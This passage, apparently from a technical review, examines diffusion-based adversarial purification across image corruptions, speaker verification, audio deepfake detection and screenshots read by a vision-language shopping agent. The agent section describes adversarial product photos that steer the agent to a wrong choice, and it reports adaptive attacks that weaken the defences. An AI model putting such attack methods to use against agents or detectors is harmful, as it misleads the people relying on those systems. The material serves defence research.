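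Distortion may also remain difficult to correct even with the right perturbation model. A slightly warped traffic sign can still be a natural image, so following the score may do little to straighten it. Stutz and colleagues designed their artificial letters so that rotating, scaling and shearing a character moved it along the manifold.

### Common corruptions and low frequencies

Yoon and colleagues tested ADP on CIFAR-10-C, a set of images with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption at five strengths. The test has no attacker. Values are accuracy in percent.

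| Defence | Average | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.89 | 42.37 | 72.74 | 86.23 | 78.83 |
| ADP without added noise | 80.49 | 84.58 | 73.12 | 86.39 | 78.89 |
| ADP with $\sigma = 0.25$ | 77.45 | 84.68 | 75.52 | 77.98 | 73.42 |

Without added noise, almost all of ADP's gain was on noisy images, the kind it had learned to clean. Accuracy changed by less than half a point on the other three groups: blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital changes such as lower contrast and JPEG compression. Adding noise helped a little with blur but made ADP less accurate than the undefended classifier on weather effects and digital changes.

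A simple calculation suggests why. Split an image into patterns of different spatial frequency, from gradual changes in brightness to fine texture. If the strength of a pattern follows a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$ across images, denoising at noise variance $\sigma^2$ multiplies it by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Natural images differ much more in their gradual changes than in their fine texture. Denoising preserves 99% of the strength of a pattern whose variance is 100 times that of the noise, but only 1% if the pattern's variance is a hundredth of the noise variance. It therefore mostly affects fine texture and leaves low-frequency changes such as fog almost untouched. This helps explain why the low-frequency attacks of Kassis and colleagues worked so well against DiffPure.

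Yoon and colleagues tried to correct the perturbation model by training the score network to undo AugMix, a method that randomly mixes simple image edits. Average accuracy without added noise rose from 80.49% to 82.63%. In an earlier result they cite, training a classifier on AugMix images instead gave 88.78%, so changing the classifier seems to work better against ordinary corruptions.

Success against corruptions does not carry over to attacks either. Chen and Lu tested DDA, a diffusion method designed to repair corrupted images while preserving their low-frequency content. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 77.92% on clean images but only 1.37% under AutoAttack at 4/255, even though the attack was computed against the classifier alone, without the purifier.

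### Speaker verification

A speaker-verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. The usual measure is the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers. A lower rate is better, and guessing gives 50%.

In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AudioPure, which adapts DiffPure to sound, on 4,000 pairs of recordings. The attacker knew the verifier but not the purifier, and added changes more than 30 decibels quieter than the speech. These changes raised the verifier's error from 1.25% to 69.35%.

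AudioPure with one diffusion step lowered the error to 3.85%. When Bai and colleagues kept the forward noise but removed the denoising, the error was almost the same (4.05%). When they removed the noise too and kept only the slight scaling of the signal, the error returned to 69.35%. With three steps, noise alone did better than the full purifier (5.95% error against 7.00%). They conclude that noising supplies most of the robustness, which is clearly true against an attacker who does not expect the noise.

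Plain Gaussian noise performed as well as AudioPure against an attacker unaware of the defence. When the attacker followed gradients through the defence, the error rose to 10.40% with AudioPure and to 41.60% with plain noise, so denoising mattered more against this stronger attacker.

The adversarial recordings that defeated plain noise produced an error of only 2.40% when no noise was added. A perturbation that works under most random draws of noise would probably also work without noise, so the attack and the test may have used the same draws. If they did, the comparison resembles the fixed-randomness tests on images, where the purifier still gave some protection after the noise became predictable.

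Bai and colleagues' own defence mixes learned noise with random noise, without denoising. A two-step version had an error of 9.35% under the adaptive attack, about the same as AudioPure. The learned noise came from training on attacked recordings and a verifier's responses to them, so the defence's success does not depend on a model of natural speech.

### Detecting synthetic speech

Purification is harder to apply to fake-speech detection, because the evidence that a recording is fake consists of faint traces left by the speech generator. An attacker alters a fake recording so that the detector accepts it as genuine. A purifier that pulled every recording towards genuine speech would remove those traces and so help the attacker.

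Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, therefore trained their diffusion model on both genuine and fake speech. The model purifies spectrograms, which show a sound's energy at each frequency over time. Training on both classes corrects the data distribution the model learns from, but strong purification still erased the traces. For AASIST, one of three detectors they tested, raising the noise level for every recording from 160 to 280 steps increased the clean error from 1.90% to 6.30% and the error under an $\ell_\infty$ attack from 20.80% to 24.40%.

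Their method, DGAP, purifies each recording lightly and checks how much the detector's score changes. If the change is large, DGAP treats the recording as attacked and purifies it strongly. Otherwise, it passes the original recording to the detector. The main test used 600 fake and 600 genuine recordings and an attacker unaware of the defence. Under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, AASIST's error was 4.25% with DGAP and 9.17% with DiffPure.

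An adaptive attack on 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings used BPDA with EOT, with 20 steps and eight random draws per step. AASIST's error rose to 25.00% with DGAP, compared with 26.67% with DiffPure, a difference well within sampling error. The attack kept the change in score just below the threshold, so DGAP flagged only about a third of attacked recordings instead of more than 90%.

Simple quantisation, which rounds the sound wave to coarser values, had an error of only 16.67% on AASIST. BPDA works better against quantisation than against diffusion purifiers, so the comparison probably favours DGAP. On the RawGAT-ST detector, DGAP had the lowest error, at 13.33%, but the errors for DiffPure and a simple frequency filter were less than one percentage point higher.

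### Screenshots read by AI agents

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests purifiers on the input to an AI agent that reads a shop's web page and picks one of five products. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images and text. The attacker knows this model but not the defence, and alters the photograph of a wrong product so that the agent picks it. The perturbations can change each colour value by up to 64/255, which is enough for people to notice, and some can survive compression and resizing.

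On 60 attacked web pages, the purifier Divide-and-Conquer kept 87.5% accuracy. JPEG compression, coarser colours and plain noise kept at most 40.0% at settings that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than Divide-and-Conquer did. On 273 further pages, the figures were 83.2% and 44.0%. The diffusion model had trained on ImageNet photographs, not web pages, but the product photographs on the pages also came from ImageNet, so the result shows little about purifying unfamiliar images.

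Divide-and-Conquer normally adds more noise where the agent's model responds most strongly. Removing this feature lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points on the first set and 1.6 on the second, both within the statistical uncertainty. SSNI, which sets the noise level from the length of the score, kept 56.7% accuracy, against 75.0% for a fixed level with the same clean accuracy. The gap was almost as large on the 273 further pages.

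SSNI failed against low-frequency perturbations because its estimate of the noise level in the altered photograph rose by only about 1%. The score has a small magnitude where an image looks natural, and a gradual change in brightness or colour can look natural even when it is large. SSNI did not help in the speaker-verification tests either, where the error was 4.05% with it and 3.85% without it.

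Divide-and-Conquer also left most of these perturbations in place. The low-frequency ones kept a median of 91% of their energy in the product photograph after purification, yet the agent usually chose correctly. The purifier seems to have disrupted the attack without removing most of the perturbation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it restores the original image.

When the attacker followed gradients through the purifier, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. With a fixed noise level of 0.2, it fell from 85.0% to 50.8%, and with JPEG compression, from 40.0% to 8.3%. The 57.5% and 50.8% figures may be too high, because on a subset of 20 pages, running the attack for three times as long and adding a restart lowered accuracy with the fixed noise level by another 15 points.

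Lin and colleagues also measured the loss of fine detail, using 250 questions about text in photographs. Shrinking each photograph to the diffusion model's usual 256 by 256 pixels before purification lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying the photographs in overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points when they took a vote over 20 runs, and by 10.8 points when they averaged the scores of four runs. Most of the loss therefore came from resizing, which makes small letters unreadable before the score model is applied.

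The attack depends on the same small areas. Without a defence, perturbations of 8/255 confined to the letters succeeded on 64% of 50 images, while perturbations of equal area elsewhere succeeded on one image in 21. In a separate test with a fixed noise level, purifying only the tiles that contained text reduced clean accuracy about as much as purifying the whole photograph. A purifier cannot avoid this loss by skipping the text, because the attack works best there.
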